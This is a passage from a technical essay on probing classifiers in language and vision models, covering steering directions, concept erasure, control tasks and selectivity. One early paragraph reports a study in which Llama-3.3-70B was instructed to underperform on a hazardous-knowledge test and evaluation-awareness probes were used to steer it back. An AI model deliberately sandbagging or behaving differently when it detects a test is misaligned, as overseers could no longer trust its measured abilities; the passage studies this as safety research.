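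Some of this advantage on the 13B model may come from the scaling rule, which sets the length of the shift to ‖δ‖ times the cosine between w and δ. A logistic direction therefore gets a shorter shift than the difference of means unless the two point the same way. Repeating the experiment with shifts of equal length would show how much of the advantage comes from shift length.

Successful steering doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from the difference between mean activations on texts with likely and unlikely endings. It classified truth poorly, yet it scored 0.70 for making the 13B model treat false statements as true. This may be because likely statements and true statements are largely the same in the Spanish data.

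A difference of means does not always steer well. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used one to distinguish test prompts from real use, with an AUROC of 0.816. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Steering with their probe directions recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. They normalised the directions and multiplied them by at most 1, so the shifts may have been too small to matter much.

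### Why probes use correlated features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin probe often uses other features even when the concept's features alone allow perfect classification. They consider a representation with separate coordinates for a concept, such as gender, and for a main task, such as predicting a person's profession. The gender coordinates alone separate the gender labels perfectly.

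The maximum-margin probe for gender may also use profession, even when this doesn't improve accuracy. This happens when profession also separates by gender the examples closest to the boundary of the best gender-only probe. Tilting that probe slightly towards profession increases the margins of those examples, and the others are far enough from the boundary that a small tilt doesn't make any of them the closest. For example, if the closest examples have a gender coordinate of 1 and a profession coordinate of 0.5, both in the direction of the correct label, their margin is 1 under the weight vector (1, 0) and 1.118 under a unit vector along (1, 0.5).

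This matters for concept erasure, because iterative null-space projection repeatedly trains a probe for a concept and projects out the direction it finds. Kumar and colleagues applied it to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a correct erasure should have left their accuracy unchanged. On MultiNLI, the task was to recognise contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Accuracy fell to chance whenever the task and concept labels were correlated. On two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60 per cent.

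Stopping sooner didn't solve the problem. On artificial text in which the concept and task labels agreed 80 per cent of the time, the classifier had begun to depend on the concept by the time its accuracy first dropped. At that point, changing only the concept in the text moved its predicted probability by about 25 points. The proof assumes a fully converged maximum-margin probe, but on the real datasets Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for a single epoch before projecting, so tilted directions evidently don't require extremely long training.

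### What remains after removing a direction

In the two-dimensional example, projecting out the LDA direction (1, −4) leaves each activation's component along (4, 1). True sentences then have values proportional to 7.4 and 0.6, and false ones to −0.6 and −7.4, so a new probe can still separate the two classes perfectly. Projecting out δ leaves only the second coordinate, which differs by topic but is 0.2 for half of each class and −0.2 for the other half. No linear probe can then do better than chance at classifying sentences as true or false.

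This holds for any property with two classes. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that if the class averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. Projecting out δ makes the averages equal, but projecting out a logistic probe's weight vector generally doesn't.

Researchers often remove the probe's direction and use the change in the model's performance to test whether the model needs the property. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether removing the direction also removes the information. Jiang trained small models of five architectures on three tasks, including tracking whether the number of ones so far in a binary string is odd (parity) and how deeply brackets are nested, then removed one direction and fitted a new probe. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and random seed, the new probe's accuracy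 was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, probe accuracy at a transformer's first layer was 1.000 before and after the removal.

Jiang explains this with the example of a layer that stores the same label y twice, as h = (y, y). If the probe happens to use the first coordinate and we remove that coordinate, a new probe can still predict y perfectly from the second. The model fails if its later layers use the first coordinate and is unaffected if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs y, because y is still available in the second coordinate.

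He then used iterative null-space projection to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. On parity and on a task of composing permutations, this cost the models between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 4 per cent. Removing a single direction had cost at most 4.9 per cent on these tasks, which would have suggested that the models hardly used the information. (An appendix gives drops of 19 and 32 per cent on parity for what appears to be the same single-direction removal, so that contrast may be smaller.)

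These results show that the models depended on something in the removed subspaces, but not necessarily on the property alone. Kumar and colleagues' argument implies that removing dozens of tilted probe directions can also remove correlated features, and removing random subspaces doesn't control for that. The problem is milder here because the probed label is the answer the model has to give. Since parity has only two classes, removing δ would also have made the label linearly unreadable in one step, with far less damage to the rest of the layer.

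Standardisation and the strength of the penalty also affected Jiang's results. Jiang standardised the activations, so converting a probe back to the original scale meant dividing each weight by that dimension's standard deviation, which enlarges the weights on dimensions that barely vary. For a pretrained Mamba model on parity, the activations varied no more along the converted direction than along a random one, so removing it had almost no effect on the model, regardless of the label's role. Strengthening the penalty by lowering scikit-learn's C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, from 1 to 1/n, where n was 64,000 examples, reduced the accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418.

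### How much directions vary in practice

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe on five overlapping portions of their data. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.82 on one model and 0.84 on the other, compared with 0.99 for differences of means. Any two portions shared three quarters of their questions, so directions from independent samples would probably agree less.

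Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, split pairs of pleased and annoyed messages into two halves with no topics in common, about 30 pairs in each. They computed a sentiment direction from each half as the difference between the mean final-token activations for pleased and annoyed messages. Across four models, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. In the least stable case, where the Yoruba cosine was 0.10, a logistic probe at the same layer still classified 62.5 per cent of messages correctly.

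In all 23 comparisons, differences of means agreed better between halves of the data than logistic weights did. But Said and colleagues favoured the difference of means by choosing each layer for that method's stability, and they used only one penalty for the logistic probes. Stability can also be misleading. At one layer, a direction with a cosine of 0.94 between halves was almost identical to the direction for sentence length.

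Both studies changed the training data and kept the training procedure fixed. Bajwa and Poesio compared the directions from five fitting methods, but for the method with learned token weights they first averaged the directions over three seeds, which hides how much the seeds differed. None of these measurements isolates the effect of the optimiser, the penalty or the number of steps. Theory and small examples show that each can change the direction, but nobody has measured how much each typically changes it for probes on large language models.

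### Useful without being unique

A natural reply is that a direction doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Two probes can have a low cosine because they differ along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and such differences barely affect their outputs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) therefore weights the cosine by the covariance of the test activations, S:

cos_S(w, v) = wᵀSv / √(wᵀSw · vᵀSv)

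The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' outputs. In the two-dimensional example, it is 0.78 for the directions (1, 0) and (1, −4), whose ordinary cosine is 0.24. In that study's experiments with truth probes, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe worked on another kind of data, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

The reply is convincing for monitoring, where two probes with nearly the same outputs are interchangeable as long as new activations resemble the test data. It is less convincing for steering, because adding a vector can push activations in directions where they normally barely vary, and the weighted cosine largely ignores those directions. Several different vectors may still steer successfully. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found over 800 mutually perpendicular vectors,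 each of which made a model write code. A researcher who only wants the model to write code can test any of these vectors directly. But the result undermines the claim that one particular vector is *the* direction along which the model represents writing code, however well it steers.

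## What does a control task measure, and does training length change it?

A control task measures how well a probe can memorise random labels for words, given a particular representation and training recipe. Researchers compare this accuracy with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on a real property. If the probe does almost as well on random labels, its success on the real property is weaker evidence that the network encodes it. Training length affects both accuracies, so it can change the difference between them. In one experiment, shorter training raised the difference for some probes, while in another, very short training could lower it.

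### Random labels that follow the word

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for probes that read one vector per word. They distinguish word types from word tokens. The word "run" is a type, and each occurrence of "run" in a text is a token. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe assigns each token one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun".

A control task assigns each word type one tag drawn at random, with common tags more likely to be drawn. Every token of that type then has the same correct answer. If the draw for "run" is "adverb", the answer is "adverb" in both "they run" and "a long run". A new probe of the same kind is trained on these labels and tested on new sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

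The network cannot have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up after it was trained. A probe predicts them by identifying each word from its vector and applying the tag paired with that word in the probe's training data. On words missing from that data, its accuracy is at chance. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose words appear in the probe's training data, plus chance on the rest.

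The labels have to recur for the test to work. Barez and colleagues describe a control task more loosely, as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". If every token got its own random label, memorising the training set would not help on new sentences. Control accuracy would stay at chance for any probe, so selectivity would be accuracy on the real task minus chance.

The same thing happens when the training and test sets have no words in common. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, gives this as one reason for not using control tasks. For some tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the training and test sets share no word sequences. The control probes then do worse than always predicting the average, so their score (R²) is negative and selectivity is higher than the real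 probe's score.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which are to always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) extends the method to pairs of words by randomly assigning one of 45 labels to each pair of word types.

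### Linear probes can memorise too

Hewitt and Liang ran their tests on ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. They trained on 39,832 English sentences and compared simple probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. For dependency edges the simple probe was bilinear, which means that it scores each pair of words with a single weight matrix. On ELMo's first layer, they found these accuracies in per cent (small mismatches come from rounding):

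| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

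Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raises its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The 0.1-point gain could easily come from memorising words, so the linear probe is the better choice here. But the linear probe also predicts 71.2 per cent of the random tags correctly, so even linear probes memorise a great deal.

The choice is harder for dependency edges, because the MLPs are 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function may miss some information about sentence structure.

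Selectivity also depends on how hard the real task is. A value of −0.7 means the random labels were slightly easier than the real ones, which is possible because the control task has only three rules to learn. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* also reports negative selectivity for two properties of dependency trees that depend more on context than on the word. Selectivity can be used to compare two probes on the same task, but comparing it between tasks means little.

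### Which layer is better at parts of speech?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suspected that this was because the first layer, which is closer to the input, makes the word itself easier to recognise. They tested linear probes on both layers and on an untrained network that processes ELMo's input vectors with random weights. Subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives the control accuracies below:

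| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Knowing the word helps a lot in tagging because many words nearly always have the same tag. A probe on layer 2 has less access to the word but is nearly as accurate, so it may rely more on what the layer encodes about grammar. The same reasoning applies to the untrained network. With one-hidden-layer probes, its accuracy is slightly higher than layer 2's (97.1 against 97.0), but its selectivity is much lower (1.6 against 8.8).

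This explanation is plausible but unproven. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on the same experiments, acknowledges that the result "merely reopens the question". The selectivity gap comes entirely from the control task, where accuracy falls by 6.0 points from layer 1 to layer 2. If two layers encoded parts of speech equally well, the one that made words harder to recognise would have the higher selectivity. Layer 2's higher selectivity is therefore evidence that its probe has less opportunity to memorise, not that the layer encodes parts of speech better.

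Training may also contribute to the gap. Hewitt and Liang used the same default settings on both layers. If activations in layer 2 vary less along the directions that identify words, a control probe learns those directions more slowly there, and its accuracy could be lower for that reason alone.

### Capping the number of steps

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes with Adam. By default, they halved the learning rate after each epoch that did not set a new lowest loss on the development data. They stopped after four such epochs in a row, or after 100,000 steps, which is about 40 epochs. To test the effect of training length, they lowered the cap to 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000 and 1,500 steps.

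Limiting training length had little effect on selectivity in part-of-speech tagging, but it made the MLP probes more selective in dependency edge prediction. Hewitt and Liang plotted these results without stating the values, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Of the six ways tested to restrict a probe, only early stopping and dropout failed to produce probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity. (Dropout sets a random part of a probe's inputs or hidden values to zero during training.) Among the methods that worked, restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points.

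Training on fewer sentences also made part-of-speech probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that the real task can be learned from fewer examples than the control task. But some of the effect would occur anyway, because a smaller training set contains fewer of the words in the test set, which lowers the maximum possible control accuracy.

Weight decay also worked, especially for dependency edges. This is a little surprising, since stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as an L2 penalty in the least-squares problems that Ali and colleagues analysed. Perhaps training for even 1,500 steps was too long to restrict the part-of-speech probes. At about 16 sentences per step, a probe has been trained on roughly 24,000 sentences by then.

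### Why one might expect a larger effect

The formula for how much of a signal gradient descent has fitted after t steps, 1 − (1 − ηv)^t, suggests that training length could matter far more. Suppose that the real signal lies along a direction of variance 0.1, the control signal lies along one of variance 0.001, and the learning rate η is 0.5:

| Steps | Real signal fitted | Control signal fitted |
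|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% |

The difference is largest after about 90 steps and almost gone after 10,000. If accuracy followed these percentages, a researcher could get nearly any selectivity by choosing when to stop training. The part-of-speech probes showed no such pattern, and there are several possible reasons.

As in the earlier two-feature example, slow fitting lowers accuracy only if the directions the probe learns faster favour the wrong label. The control task may have no such directions.

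Adam also narrows the gap. If the two directions coincide with activation dimensions, Adam needs about 10 times as many steps for the weaker direction as for the stronger one, compared with about 100 times for gradient descent.

The assumption that the control signal is weak may be wrong for ELMo. Its first layer is close to the input, so differences between words probably account for much of the variation in its activations. Frequent words also make up a large share of the test tokens, and a probe is trained on those words many times within the first epoch.

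Linearity may also limit a probe's control accuracy. The vocabulary has many more word types than the vector has dimensions, so a linear probe probably cannot fit a random tag to each one. Once the probe is close to the best linear solution, further training adds little. This cannot be the whole explanation, because an MLP can memorise many more tags, and the cap had little effect on the part-of-speech MLPs either.

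Finally, the higher caps may have made no difference because training had already ended. If the usual stopping rule still applied, a probe whose development loss stopped improving after the second epoch would finish at around 15,000 steps, whether the cap was 25,000 or 100,000.

Research on wrong labels gives the prediction mixed support. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) analyses logistic regression on two clusters of points, some with the wrong label. Gradient descent first moves the classifier towards the direction that separates the clusters, and the classifier's predictions for the mislabelled points become more accurate. Then the correctly labelled points lose influence on the gradient, and in the limit the classifier memorises every wrong label.

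*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order in neural networks trained on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers. The networks fitted the wrong answers before the correct ones when each step used the whole training set. A three-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits did the same. The paper proposes that this happens because a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one.

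Both studies mix right and wrong labels in one training set. Hewitt and Liang train separate probes for the real task and the control task, and their random labels follow a consistent rule for each word, so neither result applies directly to their setup.

### An undertrained control probe raises selectivity

A fully trained probe might get 97 per cent on the real task and 71 per cent on the control task, while one trained for less time might get 96 and 60. Selectivity would then rise from 26 to 36 percentage points, although the representation and the type of probe are the same.

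If the researcher also uses the short run for the real task, the higher selectivity correctly describes that probe, which has had less opportunity to memorise words. But it does not mean that the layer encodes parts of speech better, or that probes of this type cannot memorise.

The mistake is easier to make when researchers choose training settings for the real task and reuse them for the control. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, give each control probe the L2 penalty they chose for the corresponding real probe. This is reasonable for measuring how much a probe with exactly those settings could have memorised. But a penalty or learning rate that suits the real task may be a poor choice for random labels, and a separately tuned control probe could do better. To measure how much this type of probe can memorise, researchers should tune the control probe as carefully as the real one.

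### Is there a difference between reading and learning?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction behind control tasks. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a property T:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the property. The best probe gives the tightest bound. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a probe "reads" the property or "learns the task", and researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

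This approach also gives a clear rule for training length, which is to stop where the loss on held-out data is lowest. Selectivity doesn't give a stopping rule, because undertraining the control probe makes the result look better.

But Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that if every sentence produces different vectors, the vectors have exactly as much mutual information with grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* makes a similar point by noting that nobody would say a camera had learned to classify images just because a neural network can learn to classify its pictures.

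Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a network may make information easier to extract, and recommend that future research define ease of extraction more rigorously. Researchers usually use linear probes to study this ease, so the distinction between reading and memorising still matters for their purpose.

They also argue that the control task is unnaturally simple because each word always has the same tag, whereas in real English a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table with no trained weights solves the control task almost perfectly by returning the tag each word had in training and the most common tag for new words. If 3 per cent of test tokens are new words and the most common tag is right for a tenth of them, the table scores 97.3 per cent.

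They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, given that people learn a language partly by memorising words. A reasonable reply is that the probe memorises from its own training labels, so what it memorises is not evidence about the network.

The two groups also disagree about an error that MLPs make. Hewitt and Liang found that their MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so less often. They suspect that the MLP combines separate clues, such as the final "s" and the capital letter, in ways that ELMo does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP is more accurate overall, so on average it misrepresents the network less. That argument is weak for this task because the MLP's advantage is only 0.1 points.

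### Controlling the representation instead of the labels

In place of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which remove information from the representation. Their examples replace each vector with one that depends only on the word, ignoring its context. They call the difference in information the gain:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

where c(R) is the simplified vector. They estimate it by training one probe on each representation and subtracting the real probe's cross-entropy from the control probe's. A positive gain means that the context adds something.

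They applied this to multilingual BERT, a language model trained on about 100 languages, and used fastText word vectors as the control. For English parts of speech, the total uncertainty was 3.61 bits. With BERT's vectors, 0.23 bits remained, compared with 0.39 with fastText's, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the total. The estimated gain for parts of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages. For labels of grammatical relations, it was positive in all eleven but never much above 12 per cent.

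The negative estimates show a problem with the probes, because processing a vector cannot add information and the true gain is therefore never below zero. For Turkish parts of speech, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data. Although they trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, the errors were sometimes as large as the quantity they wanted to measure.

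### How the two controls compare

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. They split a probe's expected cross-entropy into three parts:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + K

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's, which measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictor. Cross-entropy can be low because the representation is informative, which makes I(T;R) large, or because the probe has learned to use the representation well, which makes K small.

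They then measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy:

control cross-entropy − real cross-entropy = I(T;R) + K(control) − K(real) + constant

Undertraining the control probe increases K(control), which raises selectivity, while undertraining the real probe increases K(real), which lowers it. The errors cancel only if both probes are equally far from the best possible probe. Control functions have nearly the same error, except that the control probe is trained on the simplified representation, so differences in training can affect them just as much.

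The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. This doesn't hold for Hewitt and Liang's labels, because each label follows from the word and the vector usually identifies the word. If it always does, a perfect control probe has a cross-entropy of zero, and the difference becomes

K(control) − K(real) − H(T | R)

With perfect probes for both tasks, selectivity measured this way equals −H(T | R), which is never positive. Selectivity can therefore be positive only when the control probe performs worse than the best predictor. This may be because of the probe's form, a lack of data or too little training, and the cause cannot be identified from selectivity alone.

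Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two controls in practice, using over 10,000 combinations of probe settings on multilingual BERT. They report that selectivity and gain "highly agree", but the rank correlations are only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They call these values high because correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control are no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural reading is that the ranking of probes depends heavily on which measure one uses.

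They too varied the maximum number of steps, from 1,500 to no limit. Stopping before about 24,000 steps, or four epochs, could make probes worse by both criteria, and training longer helped little. So very short training can lower selectivity, whereas Hewitt and Liang found little effect or an increase.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Zhu and Rudzicz used about 30 words per step, so 1,500 steps covered only a quarter of their English training data. They also tried only small learning rates, up to 0.0001. If they used Adam, as Hewitt and Liang did, no weight could move much further than 0.15 in 1,500 steps. In such a short run, the real probe may be badly undertrained too. The formula for the fitted fraction allows both outcomes, because the difference between the two signals first grows and then shrinks.

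### When two tests of memorisation disagree

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried to avoid the problem by using the language model itself as the probe. They appended the word in question to the sentence and had GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, predict a special token for the right tag. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens before the text. They compared this method with a linear probe and an MLP.

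To test how much each method learns by itself, they repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. They also ran a control task with a random tag for each word:

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

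On the random network, prompting barely beats always choosing the most common tag, which gives 12.58 per cent, so by this test it learns the least by itself. But on the trained network it has the highest control accuracy, which means it memorises the most by that measure. Its selectivity is therefore only 19.80, against 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for the linear probe.

Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, because it drops for all three methods when the network's weights are random. This fits the objection to the independence assumption above. A trained network can make it much easier to recognise the words that carry the random tags, even though it has not learned the tags themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix works by steering the network's processing, which helps with both real and random labels but fails when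 the weights are random.

On trained networks, where researchers use probes, prompting memorised random tags better than either alternative. Its low accuracy on a random network shows only that the prefix cannot learn much without a trained network to steer. The results therefore don't show that prompting is free of memorisation.

The size of the differences is uncertain, because the linear probe uses only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP uses a learned mixture of all layers. The last layer may make the current word harder to recognise, which would lower the linear probe's control accuracy and raise its selectivity. Li and colleagues also trained every method for only one epoch. With more training, the linear probe and the MLP might have memorised many more of the random tags, so prompting may simply memorise faster.

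## Do the control tasks used on vision models work on large language models?

The control tasks in recent vision studies would reveal little about a large language model, because they reveal little about vision models. Hewitt and Liang developed control tasks for a language model in 2019, and the studies of vision-language models, robot control and time series below all cite them. The original control was informative because it gave every occurrence of a word the same random label, which a probe could memorise in training and use again in testing. The later studies give each image, question or moment its own random label, which no probe can predict on new data. A control can work on a language model if it assigns labels to something that recurs, such as a word or the name of a city.

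### Shuffled labels in a vision-language model

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, investigated which part of a vision-language model causes its mistakes about pictures. Such a model usually has an image encoder, a projection that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use, and a language model that writes the answer. The researchers trained linear probes on each part's output. As a control, they trained the probes again with shuffled labels.

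They report control results for LLaVA-NEXT, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model called Vicuna. The real-label accuracies below are for the version with 7 billion parameters. Guessing at random gives 6.7 per cent on the first two tasks, which have 15 classes each, and 25 per cent on the other two:

| Task | Labels | Image encoder | Projection | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
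| Everyday objects | real | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| | shuffled | 10.4 | 10.6 | 15.5 |
| Dog breeds | real | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 |
| | shuffled | 4.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Counting objects | real | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| | shuffled | 23.8 | 25.7 | 9.0 |
| Relative position | real | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 |
| | shuffled | 25.4 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

Chandhok and colleagues take the low scores on shuffled labels as support for their probes, but two of the results are odd. The 15.5 per cent on everyday objects is more than twice the chance level of one in fifteen, and the sampling error on about 2,100 test images is only 0.5 points. The score is probably this high because some classes are more common than others. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how common each class is, so a probe can beat chance by always predicting the most common one.

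The 9.0 per cent accuracy on counting is harder to explain because it is 16 points below chance, with a sampling error of about 0.9 points. Random labels should not make a probe systematically wrong unless the classes have different frequencies in the training and test sets. The figure may also be a mistake, but in either case it is not evidence of a sound probe.

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing one control in both domains, because it covers the activations of both an image encoder and a language model. But the control doesn't strengthen the main finding, that information about dog breeds is easy to read from the encoder and hard to read from the language model. The control scores are 4.7 and 4.9 per cent, so subtracting them leaves the gap at about 53 points. The language model's written answers are better evidence. They are right for 31.0 per cent of the dogs,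 close to the 37.5 per cent for the probe on that model, which makes it less likely that a badly trained probe caused the drop.

### Why the control stays at chance

Suppose that a control has K possible labels and that each example's label is an independent random draw, with probability pₖ for label k. On a new example, the correct label has no connection with the activations or with anything in the training data. If the probe outputs label k for a share gₖ of the test examples, then

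expected accuracy = Σ pₖgₖ

When all labels are equally likely, this equals 1/K whatever the probe does, so selectivity ranks layers and probes exactly as the real accuracy does. When some labels are more likely than others, it is at most the largest pₖ, which a probe reaches by always choosing the most common label. The formula doesn't include the probe's size, penalty or training length. Shuffling existing labels gives practically the same result on a large dataset.

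Kim and Kim (2026) make this point about their own control in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*. They studied transformers that forecast quantities such as electricity use. One of them, PatchTST, cuts a series into stretches of 16 values and turns each stretch into a vector. Linear probes then predict properties of the stretch, such as which quarter of the range of variances it belongs to. In the control, each stretch gets one of four labels at random.

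The control probes on PatchTST scored between 25.30 and 25.33 per cent, averaged over eight datasets. Accuracy on the three main tasks rose by 26.71 points from the input embedding to the end of the first layer, and selectivity rose by 26.70. Kim and Kim say that their control marks the chance level and, unlike the original word-based control, doesn't measure the capacity of the probe.

The extra 0.3 points above 25 probably come from how they score probes. They test each probe every 500 steps during 30,000 steps of training and report the best of the 60 test accuracies. A control with fresh labels is therefore useful for measuring the upward bias from choosing a probe by its test score.

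The control task cannot detect a probe that computes the property itself. PatchTST's embedding is little more than a linear transformation of the 16 values in each stretch, yet on one dataset a small neural network with 128 hidden units predicts the variance class from it with 99.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 38.9 per cent for a linear probe. The neural network evidently recovers the raw values and learns to calculate their variance. It would still score only about 25 per cent on random labels for individual stretches, so its selectivity would be about 74 points, even though the transformer has barely processed the input at that point.

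Such a control also stays at 25 per cent however long training lasts, so it cannot be used to detect the large effects of training length in this study. On the same dataset, the linear probe after the first layer scores 70.2 per cent after 1,000 steps, 83.8 after 30,000 and 85.4 after 80,000, while the probe on the embedding stays between 38.6 and 38.7. On a weather dataset, the number of steps changes which part of the first layer appears to do more to make the variance readable. Attention, which combines information from different stretches, leads by 1.4 points after 1,000 steps, but the feed-forward network, which processes each stretch separately, leads by 2.8 after 5,000 and by 7.4 after 80,000.

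Random labels for individual examples can still be useful if the researcher wants the control probe's direction instead of its accuracy. To test whether PatchTST needs a property, Kim and Kim removed it by iterative null-space projection. For comparison, they removed the same number of directions found by probes trained on shuffled labels. For each removal, they divided the increase in forecasting error by the share of the activations' total squared length that was removed. By this measure, removing the real directions did more damage in six of nine combinations of dataset and property and less in the other three, and they call the test inconclusive. The comparison is still sensible because both sets of directions come from the same fitting procedure, whereas Jiang's random subspaces did not come from probes.

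### Random answer letters

*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) used a similar control on vision-language models that produce "latent" vectors after processing a picture and before answering. The model feeds these vectors back into itself, and they are supposed to carry visual information. The researchers trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, and tested them on V\*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about details in cluttered pictures.

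Their probes predict the correct letter, A to D, from 2,048 activations. One probe reads the state from which the model produces its answer, and another reads the latent vector. They also trained a probe on the average vector of the question's tokens, as a baseline for what the question alone gives away. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Version of the model | Answer state | Latent vector | Question tokens |
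|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.1 | 32.5 | 54.4 |
| Noise added during training | 66.0 | 41.9 | 57.5 |
| Latent training target dropped midway | 64.9 | 33.0 | 62.2 |
| Latents in two stages | 50.2 | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| Latents in three stages | 48.7 | 34.6 | 43.9 |

For the control, Zhang and colleagues gave each question a random letter and repeated the five-fold cross-validation. Selectivity was above 25 points at the answer state and below 10 at the latent vector in all five versions. They conclude that the result at the answer state is not merely due to the probe's capacity. But the probe that predicts a question's random letter was never trained on that question, so a much larger probe would also have scored about 25 per cent on the control.

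With only 191 questions, a single draw of random letters has a sampling error of about 3 points, which seems to have affected the results. In the version with added noise, the latent probe scores 41.9 per cent, so a selectivity below 10 means that the control probe scored above 31.9. Since the control probe had nothing useful to memorise, its 7-point excess over chance is most likely luck. Averaging over many random draws would remove most of this noise.

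The control also differs from the real task in how common the letters are. The correct answer is A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, while the control's random letters are equally likely. Always answering A would therefore score 37.2 per cent on the real task but only about 25 on the control. Measured against 37.2 per cent, the weakest answer-state probe's lead falls from about 24 points to 11.5. This baseline strengthens the conclusion about the latent vectors, because four of the five probes on them score below it.

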